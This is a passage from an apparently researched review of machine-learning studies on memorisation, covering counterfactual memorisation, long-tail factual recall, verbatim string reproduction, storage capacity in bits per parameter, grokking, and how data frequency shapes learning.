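Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. Their measure, counterfactual memorisation, is the memorisation score with accuracy on the label replaced by the share of a document's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding tokens.

They trained 400 small language models, of about 112 million parameters each, on each of three corpora: news articles, web pages from C4, and Wikipedia. Each model trained on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so about 100 models had seen any given document and 300 had not. On the news corpus, 85% of documents never scored above 0.2.

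The highest scores went to unusual text, such as a press report entirely in capital letters (0.65), tables, and pages that mix languages. Reports of specific events often scored in the middle, such as one about a suspended student in Texas (0.28). Notices about stock options, in which only the company and the numbers change, scored about 0.04. The hardest documents also scored low, because the models could not predict them even after training on them, so a low score does not always mean that a document was easy to predict without training on it.

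Repetition lowers this score. Among the roughly 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate, the correlation between the number of near-duplicates and the score was −0.39. If an article has ten near-duplicates, a random quarter of the corpus contains at least one of them 94% of the time (1 − 0.75^10), so models trained without the article have almost always been trained on another version of it.

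Influence between documents followed a similar pattern to influence between images. The strongest pair was two nearly identical copies of a news story, and pairs with medium influence usually reported the same event. Documents with memorisation scores above 0.4 had less influence on new text than those with somewhat lower scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of them are low-quality text that a model has to memorise to fit, but that contains nothing useful for other documents. Such text corresponds to the useless singletons in Feldman's theory.

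The experiment gives weaker support than the image study to the claim that memorisation improves accuracy. Each model was trained for 60 passes over its data, and accuracy on new text began to fall after about five. Much of the memorisation therefore accumulated while the models were getting worse at predicting new documents. Large language models are usually trained for far fewer passes, so the scores are also weak evidence of how much such a model retains from a document that appears once in its training.

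### Facts with few supporting documents

A language model can also answer a factual question correctly without being able to reproduce any document that states the answer. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared the accuracy of models on trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in their training data. For the question of where Dante was born, the relevant documents were those that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

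These counts are rough. In a sample of 300 documents, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant, so ten counted documents may include only three or four that state the fact.

Questions about obscure subjects seem to be difficult because models have to recall the answer, not because the questions are inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked this with human annotators who could read the relevant text, and the annotators did best on the questions with the fewest documents. Language models showed the same trend when they received the right paragraph along with the question.

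Kandpal and colleagues then took 100 questions from each frequency band and deleted all the documents relevant to them from C4, about 30% of the corpus. They trained a second model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on questions with few, because the original model had answered those poorly too. The causal evidence is therefore about common facts.

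The link with frequency also appears in newer open models. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat models, small open language models trained on the public corpus FineWeb-Edu. Without access to documents, the models were more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in 51 or more training documents as on those whose answers appeared in 1 to 5. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) studied how models with 163 million parameters learn to compare countries and people. Models of this size could not reliably learn rare facts from natural text, so the researchers mixed synthetic data about those facts into the natural corpus.

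Larger models answer more of the rare questions, but it is unclear how far this trend continues. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated it for BLOOM on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and concluded that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people who can read the source text. That figure is far beyond the range of their data, which came from one family of 2022 models, so I would not use it as a forecast for models with different data and training methods. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of the field, describes persistent failures on rare knowledge despite better average performance.

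The size of the effect is hard to compare across these papers because they define "rare" differently. Kandpal and colleagues use fewer than 100 documents, *NanoKnow* uses 1 to 5, and the tail group in *LUMOS* (2026) requires exactly one appearance in the corpus. Many developers also don't publish their training data, so *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tested 32 open and proprietary models, took frequencies from a public corpus that may differ from what any of them trained on. It therefore treats its findings about exposure as associations.

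### Strings that a model reproduces

Research on privacy and copyright usually asks whether a model can reproduce its training text word for word. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, studied Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They count a string as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly. They then sort these strings by simple rules:

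- Recited strings have at least 6 duplicates in the corpus. Many are software licences, religious texts or standard web-page code.
- Reconstructed strings follow a template that repeats or counts upwards, such as "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3". A model can continue such a string correctly even if it was never in the training data.
- Recollected strings are the rest, meaning those with few duplicates and no such template.

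Recitation accounted for most memorised strings in every model. Recollection grew fastest with model size, from 4.5% of memorised strings at 70 million parameters to 11.3% at 12 billion. If the recollected strings really are rare and unpredictable, larger models store more of the long tail word for word.

However, many of the recollected strings are legal or religious texts. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that the models store small differences between translations or numbering schemes. Such a passage has many near-duplicates, even if it has few exact ones.

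Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether the categories match what happens inside the models. They trained image-recognition networks to sort strings by Pythia's attention weights, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The networks should be able to tell recited strings from recollected ones if the two depend on different mechanisms, but they often could not. With the scheme of Prashanth and colleagues, the score for the worst-recognised category was 64.7%. A simpler scheme reached 89.0%. Its three categories are strings that the model can largely guess from their first half, strings that it has to recall, and strings that it has not memorised. Three categories are easier to tell apart than four, but after a correction for this, the simpler scheme still did better than the best four-category alternative.

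Dentan and colleagues conclude that verbatim memorisation of strings seen only a few times may be an illusion. They cite earlier work in which a model memorised random strings only after seeing at least a few dozen copies. I think their evidence is stronger against the claim that recollection is a separate mechanism than against the claim that it happens at all, because a model could use the same attention patterns for a string it has seen twice and one it has seen a thousand times.

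Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, estimate how much apparent memorisation is really the production of common text. Let p be the beginning of a string and s its continuation. By Bayes' rule,

P(s | p) = P(s) × P(p | s) / P(p)

The probability of a string s after a beginning p can be high because s is common everywhere, or because s is closely tied to p. Tiwari and colleagues count s as memorised only if both P(s | p) and the ratio P(s | p) / P(s) are high. They estimate P(s) by averaging the probability the model assigns to s after many random beginnings from the training data.

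Suppose a model gives "John Doe" a probability of 0.5 after "The murder was committed by" and 0.05 after an average prompt, a ratio of 10. If it gives a phone number a probability of 0.5 after its owner's name and one in a billion otherwise, the ratio is 500 million. A threshold between these ratios would count only the phone number as memorised.

In the largest OPT and LLaMA models tested, 55 to 90% of the strings that the usual test counts as memorised failed the stricter one. About 40% failed even in a collection where every string occurs only once in the training data, so a singleton can still be easy to predict. The exact shares depend on the thresholds. The new measure had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation, but this figure comes from only 50 pairs and a small model.

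### Four meanings of "memorised"

These studies measure different things, and extra copies of an example can push the measures in opposite directions.

| What researchers measure | Test | Effect of more copies |
|---|---|---|
| A label (Feldman and Zhang) | Is the label right more often when the example was in training? | Lower score |
| A document (Zhang and colleagues) | Does the model predict its tokens better when it was in training? | Lower score |
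| A string (Prashanth and colleagues) | Does the model reproduce it exactly? | More memorisation |
| A fact (Kandpal and colleagues) | Does the model answer a question about it? | More knowledge |

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, show this disagreement within a single experiment. They trained a language model on an artificial language with a known grammar and followed three strings of different frequencies. They first counted a string as memorised once the model predicted it well enough to pass a fixed threshold. By this measure, the model memorised the most common string first, in epoch 6, and the others in epochs 10 and 12. The order reversed when they compared the model with one that had never trained on the string. A common string shares more grammar rules with the rest of the data, so a model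 can predict it well without having seen it, and memorisation by the second measure starts later.

In *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) list seven main definitions of memorisation. They object that one of these, exact memorisation, is only accuracy on the training text.

Feldman's theorem is about labels, so it applies directly to the measurements on images. It extends to documents by analogy, if each next token counts as a label. It also bears on facts, because a model that doesn't retain an arbitrary fact from the only document containing it will get questions about that fact wrong. When a fact appears in 10,000 documents, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so the memorisation score for each document is close to zero even though the model has learned the fact.

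The theorem does not explain why models reproduce software licences verbatim. A licence with thousands of copies is not a singleton, and a model can predict most of 32 consecutive tokens well without being able to reproduce the whole sequence. Brown and colleagues' extension to text prediction does not cover licences either, because its strings consist of random bits.

The theorem gives the extra error a model incurs if it fails to memorise the tail, but it does not imply that models will memorise it. The poor answers to rare questions are therefore compatible with the theorem, since a large model that makes few passes over its data may fail to memorise the tail and incur that error.

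### Repetition and predictability in natural text

When a model reproduces a sentence from a common software licence, it may have memorised the sentence from thousands of exact copies in its training data. But the sentence also has many near-copies in other licences, and its stock legal phrases would be fairly easy to predict even for a model that had never seen this licence. Frequency, simplicity and near-duplication tend to vary together in natural corpora, so a correlation between the number of copies and memorisation does not show how much the copies contributed.

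Removing a single copy does not help, because the counterfactual score will be close to zero whether the model relies on the remaining copies or on general knowledge of legal English. Removing every exact copy leaves the near-copies, and removing those too takes away much of the legal English from which the model learned the style. Kandpal and colleagues faced a similar problem when their deletions for a few hundred questions removed almost a third of C4.

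Statistical controls have a related weakness. Prashanth and colleagues found that low perplexity, meaning that the model assigns a string high probability, is strongly associated with memorisation. But they measured perplexity in the trained model, which may assign the string high probability because it has memorised it. The ratio used by Tiwari and colleagues has the same limit. It distinguishes a continuation tied to one beginning from one that is likely whatever the beginning, but the second kind may be likely because it appeared many times in the training data.

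The evidence on natural data therefore shows what models memorise more clearly than why they memorise it. To separate the effects of repetition and predictability, a researcher has to randomise how often a string appears, for example by inserting made-up text into the corpus.

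## Memorisation measured on random strings and complete task tables

Random strings cannot be predicted, so a model can complete one only if it has stored it. Morris and colleagues used this property to measure memorisation in bits.

### Counting the bits that a model stores

The measure comes from data compression. If a model gives a string probability p, a code based on the model's predictions needs about −log₂ p bits to record that string. An untrained model needs the full 704 bits for each string of 64 tokens, or 11 bits per token. Suppose that after training it gives one of the strings a probability of 1 in 2^100. The code now needs only 100 bits, so the model has stored 604 bits about that string. Over the whole training set,

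total memorisation = sum over all strings of (704 + log₂ p)

In natural text, the saved bits have two sources. Morris and colleagues use "generalisation" for a model's information about the process that generated the data, and "unintended memorisation" for its information about the particular dataset. A sentence of 20 tokens takes 220 bits to encode if every token is equally likely. If a perfect model of English needs 60 bits for it and the trained model needs 40, then 160 of the 180 saved bits come from generalisation and 20 from unintended memorisation. For a random string, even a perfect model of the process needs all 704 bits, so all the saved bits come from unintended memorisation.

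Morris and colleagues trained models of the same size on larger and larger sets of random strings. When the set is small, a model stores nearly all of it, and each added string raises the total stored by about 704 bits. The total levels off at about 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. At 3.6 bits, a model with a million parameters can store 3.6 million bits, or about 5,100 strings. If it trains on 50,000 strings, it still stores about 3.6 million bits, an average of 72 of the 704 bits in each string.

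On real text, by contrast, total unintended memorisation rose until it filled the model's capacity, then fell as the dataset grew further and the models began to generalise. Morris and colleagues first described this turning point as the start of "grokking", but the abstract of the 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, reports the same pattern without the word. Grokking normally means generalisation that appears within one training run, long after the network has fitted its training set, whereas Morris and colleagues compared separate models trained on datasets of different sizes.

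The measurement on text is also less exact, because it depends on the language model used to approximate the true distribution. In the example above, a weaker approximating model might encode the sentence in 75 bits instead of 60, and the estimate of unintended memorisation would rise from 20 bits to 35 without any change in the trained model.

A model's capacity limits how much it can memorise but doesn't determine which examples it memorises. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store about 25 billion bits. Spread evenly over the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, that is 0.0017 bits per token, or less than 2 bits for a page of 1,000 tokens. But the same capacity could hold about 760 million random ten-digit phone numbers, at 33 bits each, so a model could still memorise many rare items despite the low average.

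### Two bits per parameter for facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had earlier found a lower figure using made-up biographies. Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, in sentences such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." The employer determines the place of work, while the other attributes and the pronoun are random and together carry 47.6 bits per person. With a million people's names drawn from 160 million possible names, each name adds about 7 bits, which brings the total for all the biographies to roughly 55 million bits.

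When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for models of 1 million to 500 million parameters, whatever their depth or width. When each fact appeared 100 times, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. A model would therefore need about 27 million parameters to store the million biographies with 1,000 appearances per fact, and about 55 million with 100.

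The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits comes partly from what the researchers counted. Morris and colleagues counted every token, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the names and attribute values, so their figure leaves out any capacity the model used to store the wording of sentences. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person a single biography with fixed wording, the capacity for facts was slightly lower, which they attribute to the model memorising sentence structures.

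The gap may also arise because a fact takes more capacity to store if the model has to be able to retrieve it in answer to a question. The fixed biographies are evidence against this. Earlier work by the same researchers had found that models trained on such data could answer questions about almost none of the facts, yet these models still stored close to 2 bits per parameter. Neither group applied both measures to the same trained models, so it is unclear how much of the gap the difference in counting explains. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

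Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that small transformers memorised only 0.785 bits per parameter. The models had to store random labels for sequences of four random tokens. Only the labels counted towards this figure, since the models never had to predict the tokens. Training also included strong weight decay and dropout (switching off a random part of the network at each step), both of which make memorisation harder.

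| Experiment | What counts as stored | Training conditions | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | every token of a random string | no rule to learn | 3.5 to 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | names and attribute values | 1,000 presentations per fact | about 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | names and attribute values | 100 presentations per fact | about 1 |
| Song and Ye | one random label per example | dropout and strong weight decay | 0.785 |

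Capacity in this sense is the most that researchers got a model to store. It depends on the training procedure and the kind of data as well as the number of parameters, so a different procedure might get the model to store more.

For natural data, how often a model sees a fact during training may matter more than the model's maximum capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, BLOOM's 176 billion parameters could hold 352 billion bits of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits. Yet Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM got most questions wrong when its training data had around 10 relevant documents. Lack of capacity is unlikely to explain these errors.

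Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed useful biographies with junk text. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20, even though the model saw each useful fact 100 times. When it saw each one 1,000 times, capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3. Putting a special marker in front of every useful biography reduced the 20-fold loss to about twofold. Much of the loss therefore occurred because the useful text was hard to distinguish from the junk, and some because the junk took up capacity. A web corpus contains a lot of junk and many facts that appear fewer than 100 times, so 2 bits per parameter is probably far too optimistic for facts in the long tail.

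### The race between storing a table and learning its rule

One rule determines every entry in a modular arithmetic table, unlike in a set of random strings. Song and Ye used the table for division modulo a prime number p, which has p(p − 1) entries because division by zero has no answer. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. They trained each network on a random half of the table and tested it on the other half.

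A network can get the training half right by storing the answers or by learning to divide. For p = 113, the training half has 6,328 entries. Song and Ye count log₂(p + 2) bits for each entry, because the networks choose among the 113 numbers and two symbols. Storing all the answers therefore takes about 43,300 bits, which requires about 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits per parameter.

Grokking did not begin at this size, the smallest at which a network can memorise the whole training set before it generalises. Networks somewhat above this size had the capacity to store all the answers, but they still learned the rule first and generalised without delay.

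Song and Ye explain this by comparing two times, both measured in epochs (passes through the training data):

- The generalisation time is how long a network takes to reach 99% accuracy on the withheld half of the table.
- The memorisation time is how long a network of the same size takes to reach 99% training accuracy on random data with the same number of bits to store.

If generalisation is faster, the network learns the rule before it could have stored the answers. If memorisation is faster, the network fits the training set first and generalises later, which is called grokking. Larger networks take less time to do either, but as size increases, memorisation time at first falls faster than generalisation time. Small networks therefore tend to generalise immediately, while larger ones grok.

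The memorisation time depends mostly on how full the network is. If f is the number of bits to store divided by the network's estimated capacity, the measurements roughly follow

memorisation time ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1 f) epochs

For p = 113, this formula gives about 3,100 epochs for a network with 110,000 parameters, which has to fill half its capacity. It gives about 37 epochs for a network with 550,000 parameters, which has to fill only a tenth.

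Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the size at which the two times crossed and the size at which grokking was observed to begin ranked the primes in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.988). However, the crossing size was too large, typically by 48%. Ten primes is also a small sample, and Song and Ye found that the offset changes with the training settings, so anyone using the method would have to recalibrate it for each new setup.

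They then extrapolated to larger primes. A larger table takes longer to memorise, while the generalisation time given by their fitted formula falls slightly as p grows. Very large networks also generalise quickly, so grokking should occur only within a range of sizes, and this range should narrow as p increases. The formulas predict that the range disappears at p ≈ 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. For larger p, there should be no network size at which every run groks.

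The prediction was roughly right. No size tested at p = 193, 197 or 199 showed a delay in all ten runs, but five cases at p = 173, 181 and 191 did. Some individual runs also grokked beyond the predicted limit, including 30 of the 190 runs at p = 199.

Their definition of grokking is broad, since it includes a delay of just one epoch. When they repeated the experiment for 24 combinations of prime and network size, the shortest delay in each was between 0 and 16 epochs. The study therefore predicts where memorisation starts to finish before generalisation, but not a delay of thousands of epochs.

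### Partial rules and uncertain value

These designs suit questions about limits and turning points, such as how many bits a model can store and when it learns a rule. Natural language falls between random strings and a complete table. Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", a smaller group follows the pattern of "sang" and "rang", and "went" follows neither. A model can save bits by learning the general rule and the smaller pattern, but it has to store the exceptions individually. Near-duplicates are also intermediate cases, since a model that has stored one version of a licence needs only a few more bits to store the next. Neither random strings nor an intact arithmetic table contains such cases, although researchers can add exceptions to a table by corrupting some of its labels.

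The value of a rare example is also certain in both designs, whereas Feldman's argument depends on singletons whose value the learner cannot determine. When a model runs out of room for random strings, no string is more useful to keep than another, so the plateau at 3.6 bits does not show which rare examples a model would keep if some were more useful.

### Delayed generalisation in language-model pretraining

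Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict web text. It usually makes about one pass over the data, so the model does not keep training on examples it has already fitted. Pretraining also has no natural counterpart to the withheld half of a division table. Two studies have looked for delayed generalisation under these conditions, each with its own substitute for a training and test set.

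Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten saved stages of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorised once the model predicted it well and kept doing so until the end of pretraining. To measure generalisation, they gave each saved model light extra training in following instructions, then tested it on benchmarks for mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. Finally, they matched groups of training texts with similar benchmark questions.

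They found no single moment at which the whole model generalised, but they did find what they call local grokking. Within matched groups, benchmark accuracy rose after the model's predictions on the training texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts that the model learned later.

The main weakness is the definition of memorisation. Li, Fan and Zhou acknowledge that a model that makes only one pass over its data may predict a text accurately before training on it. Such a text would have a memorisation score near zero. Solving a mathematics problem is also harder than predicting the next word of a page about mathematics, so a delay between the two could arise without a switch from storing examples to learning rules.

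OLMoE sends each input through only a few of its many sub-networks, so the researchers could also look for such a switch in the routes that inputs took. After the predictions had levelled off, different texts began to take more similar routes, and this similarity correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy. That is consistent with a shift towards shared procedures. But any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly across a handful of saved models, even if neither causes the other.

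Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the extra training makes it unclear whether the delay comes from pretraining alone. They avoid the extra training by testing grammar, which they can measure from a model's predictions. Each test pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability.

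They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens from C4. A test counted as exposed if its key phrase, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", appeared word for word in those tokens. The other tests were the withheld set. They compared how many training steps the models needed to reach 80% accuracy on each group.

Of the 67 sets of grammar tests in the collection, 61 were unsuitable, for instance because the models learned them too early or never learned them well. In five of the remaining six, the exposed tests reached 80% first, usually with a lead of 100 to 900 steps in a run of 2,000. The sixth set showed no delay. Dividing the tests at random into groups of the same sizes did not reproduce the delays in those five sets.

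Muckatira and colleagues call the result an analogue of grokking and distinguish it from the long gap in classical experiments. Word frequency complicates even this more modest reading. A phrase that appears in 200 million tokens probably contains more common words than one that does not. A model needs to know that "sketches" is plural before it can apply the rule to it, and it would learn this later for a rarer noun. The model could therefore succeed on the exposed tests first even if it used the same general rule for both groups from the start. The random divisions don't rule this out, because they mix common and rare words in both groups.

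## Clean tasks given a power law or noise

To isolate the effect of one property of natural data, several groups have started with a clean task and changed only that property, such as how often each case appears or the share of labels that are correct.

### Learning from context or in the weights

A language model can use information stored in its parameters (in-weights learning) or information in its prompt (in-context learning). For example, if a prompt explains that a "dax" is a kind of hammer, the model can use the word correctly two lines later without any change to its parameters. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested which properties of the data lead to each kind of learning.

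The experiments used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence has eight drawings, each followed by its label, and then a ninth drawing whose label the network has to predict. Every character keeps the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise all the labels. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also appears three times among the first eight, so the network could instead copy the label from earlier in the sequence. Natural text is also bursty. For example, a surname that is rare in the whole corpus may appear ten times in one news story.

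Two tests separate the abilities. The in-context test uses two characters that were absent from training and randomly labels them 0 and 1, so the network can learn the labels only from the examples in the sequence. The in-weights test uses a familiar character with its usual label but leaves it out of the first eight drawings, so the network has to remember the label from training.

When all characters were equally common, Chan and colleagues found a tradeoff between in-context learning and in-weights learning. Raising the share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and worsened in-weights learning. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many rare characters.

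They then made some characters more common than others, using a Zipf distribution and varying its exponent. They rotated and flipped the drawings to get 12,800 characters and kept 90% of sequences bursty. With an exponent of 0 (equal frequencies), the network learned only from context. With steep distributions, it memorised the common characters and lost the ability to learn from context. An exponent of 1 gave high accuracy on both tests. At this exponent, the ten most common characters make up about 29% of all appearances, compared with 0.08% under equal frequencies, while thousands of characters remain rare.

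Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1. Chan and colleagues call the match a coincidence and warn that the best exponent may depend on the training set-up. The architecture also matters, because recurrent networks (an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time) never learned from context when trained on the same kind of data.

For every exponent, accuracy on the in-weights test stayed at chance for all but the ten most common characters. The network could copy the label in 90% of the training sequences, so it lost little by not memorising it. The result therefore need not conflict with Feldman's theory, in which a learner has to memorise rare cases to reach the best accuracy. Copying is less reliable in natural text, where an article may name an obscure town five times but give its population once.

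### Biographies with uneven exposure

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which the context gives no help. They adapted the made-up biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li also used to measure storage capacity. The network must predict details such as a person's birthplace and employer from the person's name. Each biography uses newly chosen sentence templates, and the test uses templates that the network never saw for that person, so it must know the fact and not just the wording to answer correctly.

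With equal exposure, learning had three phases. The network first learned which answers are common overall, such as how often each city appears as a birthplace. It then made almost no progress for a long time, and finally began to learn facts about particular people. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people.

Zucchet and colleagues traced the plateau to the network's attention patterns. During the plateau, the network learns to use a person's name when it predicts a fact about that person. To test this explanation, they trained a new network but replaced its attention patterns with those of a network that had passed the plateau, and the new network had no plateau.

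Using the name is a skill that works for everyone, so a network can learn it from a few people who appear often, but it has to learn the facts themselves person by person. Uneven exposure should therefore shorten the plateau and slow down the last phase, and it did in the experiments. The plateau was shortest with a power-law exponent between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the number of people. Steeper distributions lengthened it again, probably because the network overfitted to the most common people.

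Rare people appear much less often as the exponent rises. With 64,000 people, the rarest person appears about a third as often as under equal exposure when the exponent is 0.7, and about a twelfth as often when it is 1. In another run, 8,000 "celebrities" out of 128,000 people each appeared eight times as often as anyone else. After 16,000 training steps, the network answered questions about the celebrities correctly but was right only about half the time about the others.

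Because the two phases favour different distributions, Zucchet and colleagues also changed the distribution during training. They trained a network on a subset of the people, then switched to everyone in equal proportion. With 128,000 people, it reached 94.9% accuracy. A network trained only on 83,000 people learned nearly all of their facts, but that amounts to only 63.3% accuracy across the full 128,000. So the gain did not come merely from learning fewer people. Most of these experiments used a single run per setting, although earlier runs with five random seeds had varied little.

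Frequencies can affect the order of learning in natural text too. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* tested this by selecting passages so that every country or person appeared about equally often. Models learning to compare countries from ordinary text went through an early phase in which their accuracy depended strongly on how common the names were. This phase was much weaker with the balanced text, and it nearly disappeared when the added synthetic data were also balanced. Selecting passages by name may also change their topics, so this test is less clean than the one with biographies.

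### A power law over the rules of a grammar

The third experiment gives the data a hierarchy as well as a long tail. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) generated sequences from an artificial grammar. A label expands into two symbols, each of those expands into two more, and so on down to the tokens. Every symbol has several possible expansions, or rules, which are equally likely in the clean version. In the skewed version, the k-th most common rule at one level has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a), with a > 0.

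One task is classification, in which a network is given all the tokens and has to recover the label. For a grammar with two levels, 25 symbols per level and 25 rules per symbol, the theory predicts that the network can learn all the rules at around 25 × 25² = 15,625 training examples if the rules are equally common. The error then falls in a single S-shaped drop.

Now let a = 1 at the bottom level. The most common rule accounts for 62% of uses and the rarest for 0.1%. The number of examples needed to learn a rule is inversely proportional to its frequency, so it runs from about 1,000 for the most common rule to about 627,000 for the rarest. The single drop becomes a long decline, in which

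classification error ∝ P^(−a/(1+a))

for P training examples. With a = 1, four times as much data halves the error.

P examples are enough to learn the rules whose frequency is above some constant divided by P, which are roughly the first P^(1/(1+a)) rules. The rules beyond rank K have a combined frequency proportional to K^(−a). Setting K to P^(1/(1+a)) makes this proportional to P^(−a/(1+a)), which gives the exponent. A learner that only stores items from a Zipf distribution has the same exponent. The hierarchy determines how much data the network needs before the decline begins. Image-recognition networks trained on such sequences followed the predicted curves closely.

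The other task is to predict the last token from the ones before it, as a language model does. In this task the exponent did not depend on a, so the loss above its final level fell at the same rate whether the rules were equally common or differed extremely in frequency.

The two tasks differ because next-token prediction is learned gradually even when all rules are equally common. The network first learns how the last token depends on the one token before it, then on the previous three, then on the previous seven. More distant tokens are more weakly related to the last one, so each stage needs much more data. The grammar in this test had 32 symbols per level and 8 rules per symbol, so each further stage takes about 8² = 64 times as many examples and cuts the excess loss to about 8/32, or a quarter, of its previous value. Since 64 is 4 cubed, the excess loss falls as P^(−1/3), where P is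 the number of examples.

Rare rules still take longer to learn. With a = 1, the rarest of the eight rules takes 64 times as many examples as the most common one. But this factor is the same at every stage, so it spreads out each stage without changing the distance between stages. In classification, the clean task has only one stage, and the spread between common and rare rules is the only reason for a gradual decline.

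The power law does change the final loss in next-token prediction, and it sets the shape of the curve within the first stage, when the network has to memorise which short sequences occur.

The result for next-token prediction may not carry over to text, because the grammar has a fixed number of rules, so its tail ends. A web corpus keeps producing new rare words as it grows, so the delay from rare items may not stay constant. The formulas also require a frequency exponent above 1, which excludes the ordinary form of Zipf's law for words. Cagnetta and colleagues mention other simplifications, including that every sequence has a tree of the same shape.

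*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports a similar lack of change on a different artificial task, whose problems have several levels of difficulty. When the frequencies of the levels followed a power law instead of being equal, the networks still learned easier problems before harder ones, and the same explanation still fitted the overall loss curve.

### Skewed inputs and the number of circuits

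How often different examples appear in the training data can also affect what researchers find inside a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks to compute logic gates, such as "exactly one of the two inputs is true". The networks had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, so the researchers could search them exhaustively.

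The researchers looked for two kinds of explanation. A circuit is a subset of the neurons and connections that gives every correct answer without the rest of the network. An algorithm is a logical formula, such as "A or B, but not both", whose intermediate steps match groups of neurons. To check a match, they overwrote the neurons' activations and tested whether the output changed as the formula predicted. A single network usually had many circuits and a few algorithms.

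Méloux and colleagues trained 100 networks, varying how often each of the four possible inputs appeared. They measured the balance by entropy, which is 2 bits when the inputs are equally common and about 0.8 bits when one input makes up 86% of the data and the other three share the rest equally.

| Quantity | Change per extra bit of entropy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | −326 | 0.001 |
| Ways to label one circuit's neurons with logic gates | +1,235 | 0.029 |
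| Algorithms | −0.21 | 0.857 |

Skewed data therefore led to more circuits for the same behaviour, while the number of algorithms did not change significantly. The size of the increase in circuits is unreliable, because the fitted line starts at 556 circuits and falls to an impossible −96 at 2 bits.

The result for algorithms is also weaker than it looks. If the p-value comes from an ordinary linear regression, the 95% interval for the change runs from about −2.5 to +2.1 algorithms per bit. The networks in the main experiment had an average of 2.7 algorithms, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a large one.

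Random noise in the inputs affected circuits differently, lowering their average number from 52.3 to 28.6 but raising the number of ways to label each circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. The average number of algorithms was 2.70 without noise and 2.56 with it, again not a significant difference. A circuit count from a network trained on balanced, exact inputs would therefore be a poor estimate for networks trained on other data.

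### Modular addition with wrong labels

Modular arithmetic is convenient for studying wrong labels because the rule gives the correct answer to every sum. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks with one layer of 256 hidden neurons on 30% of the 9,409 possible sums modulo 97, after replacing up to 30% of the training labels with random wrong answers.

In networks trained on correct labels, most neurons had input weights that rose and fell like a wave when plotted against the numbers from 0 to 96. Each of these neurons had one wave for the first number, one for the second and one for the answer. All three waves had the same frequency (how often a wave repeats), and the answer's phase (how far its wave is shifted) was the sum of the other two.

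This relation makes the network add. As in the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed, each number corresponds to an angle on a circle, and the angles of the two numbers add up to the angle of the answer. A single neuron gives only a rough indication of the answer, but the errors of many neurons cancel out.

Wrong labels reduced the number of neurons with clear waves, but in those neurons the phases still added up almost exactly at every noise level. Swaroop then built an idealised copy of each network by replacing each neuron's weights with perfect waves of the same frequency and phases.

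| Wrong training labels | Test accuracy of the trained network | Idealised copy | Idealised copy from early in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.9% | 85.2% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 99.5% | 84.0% |
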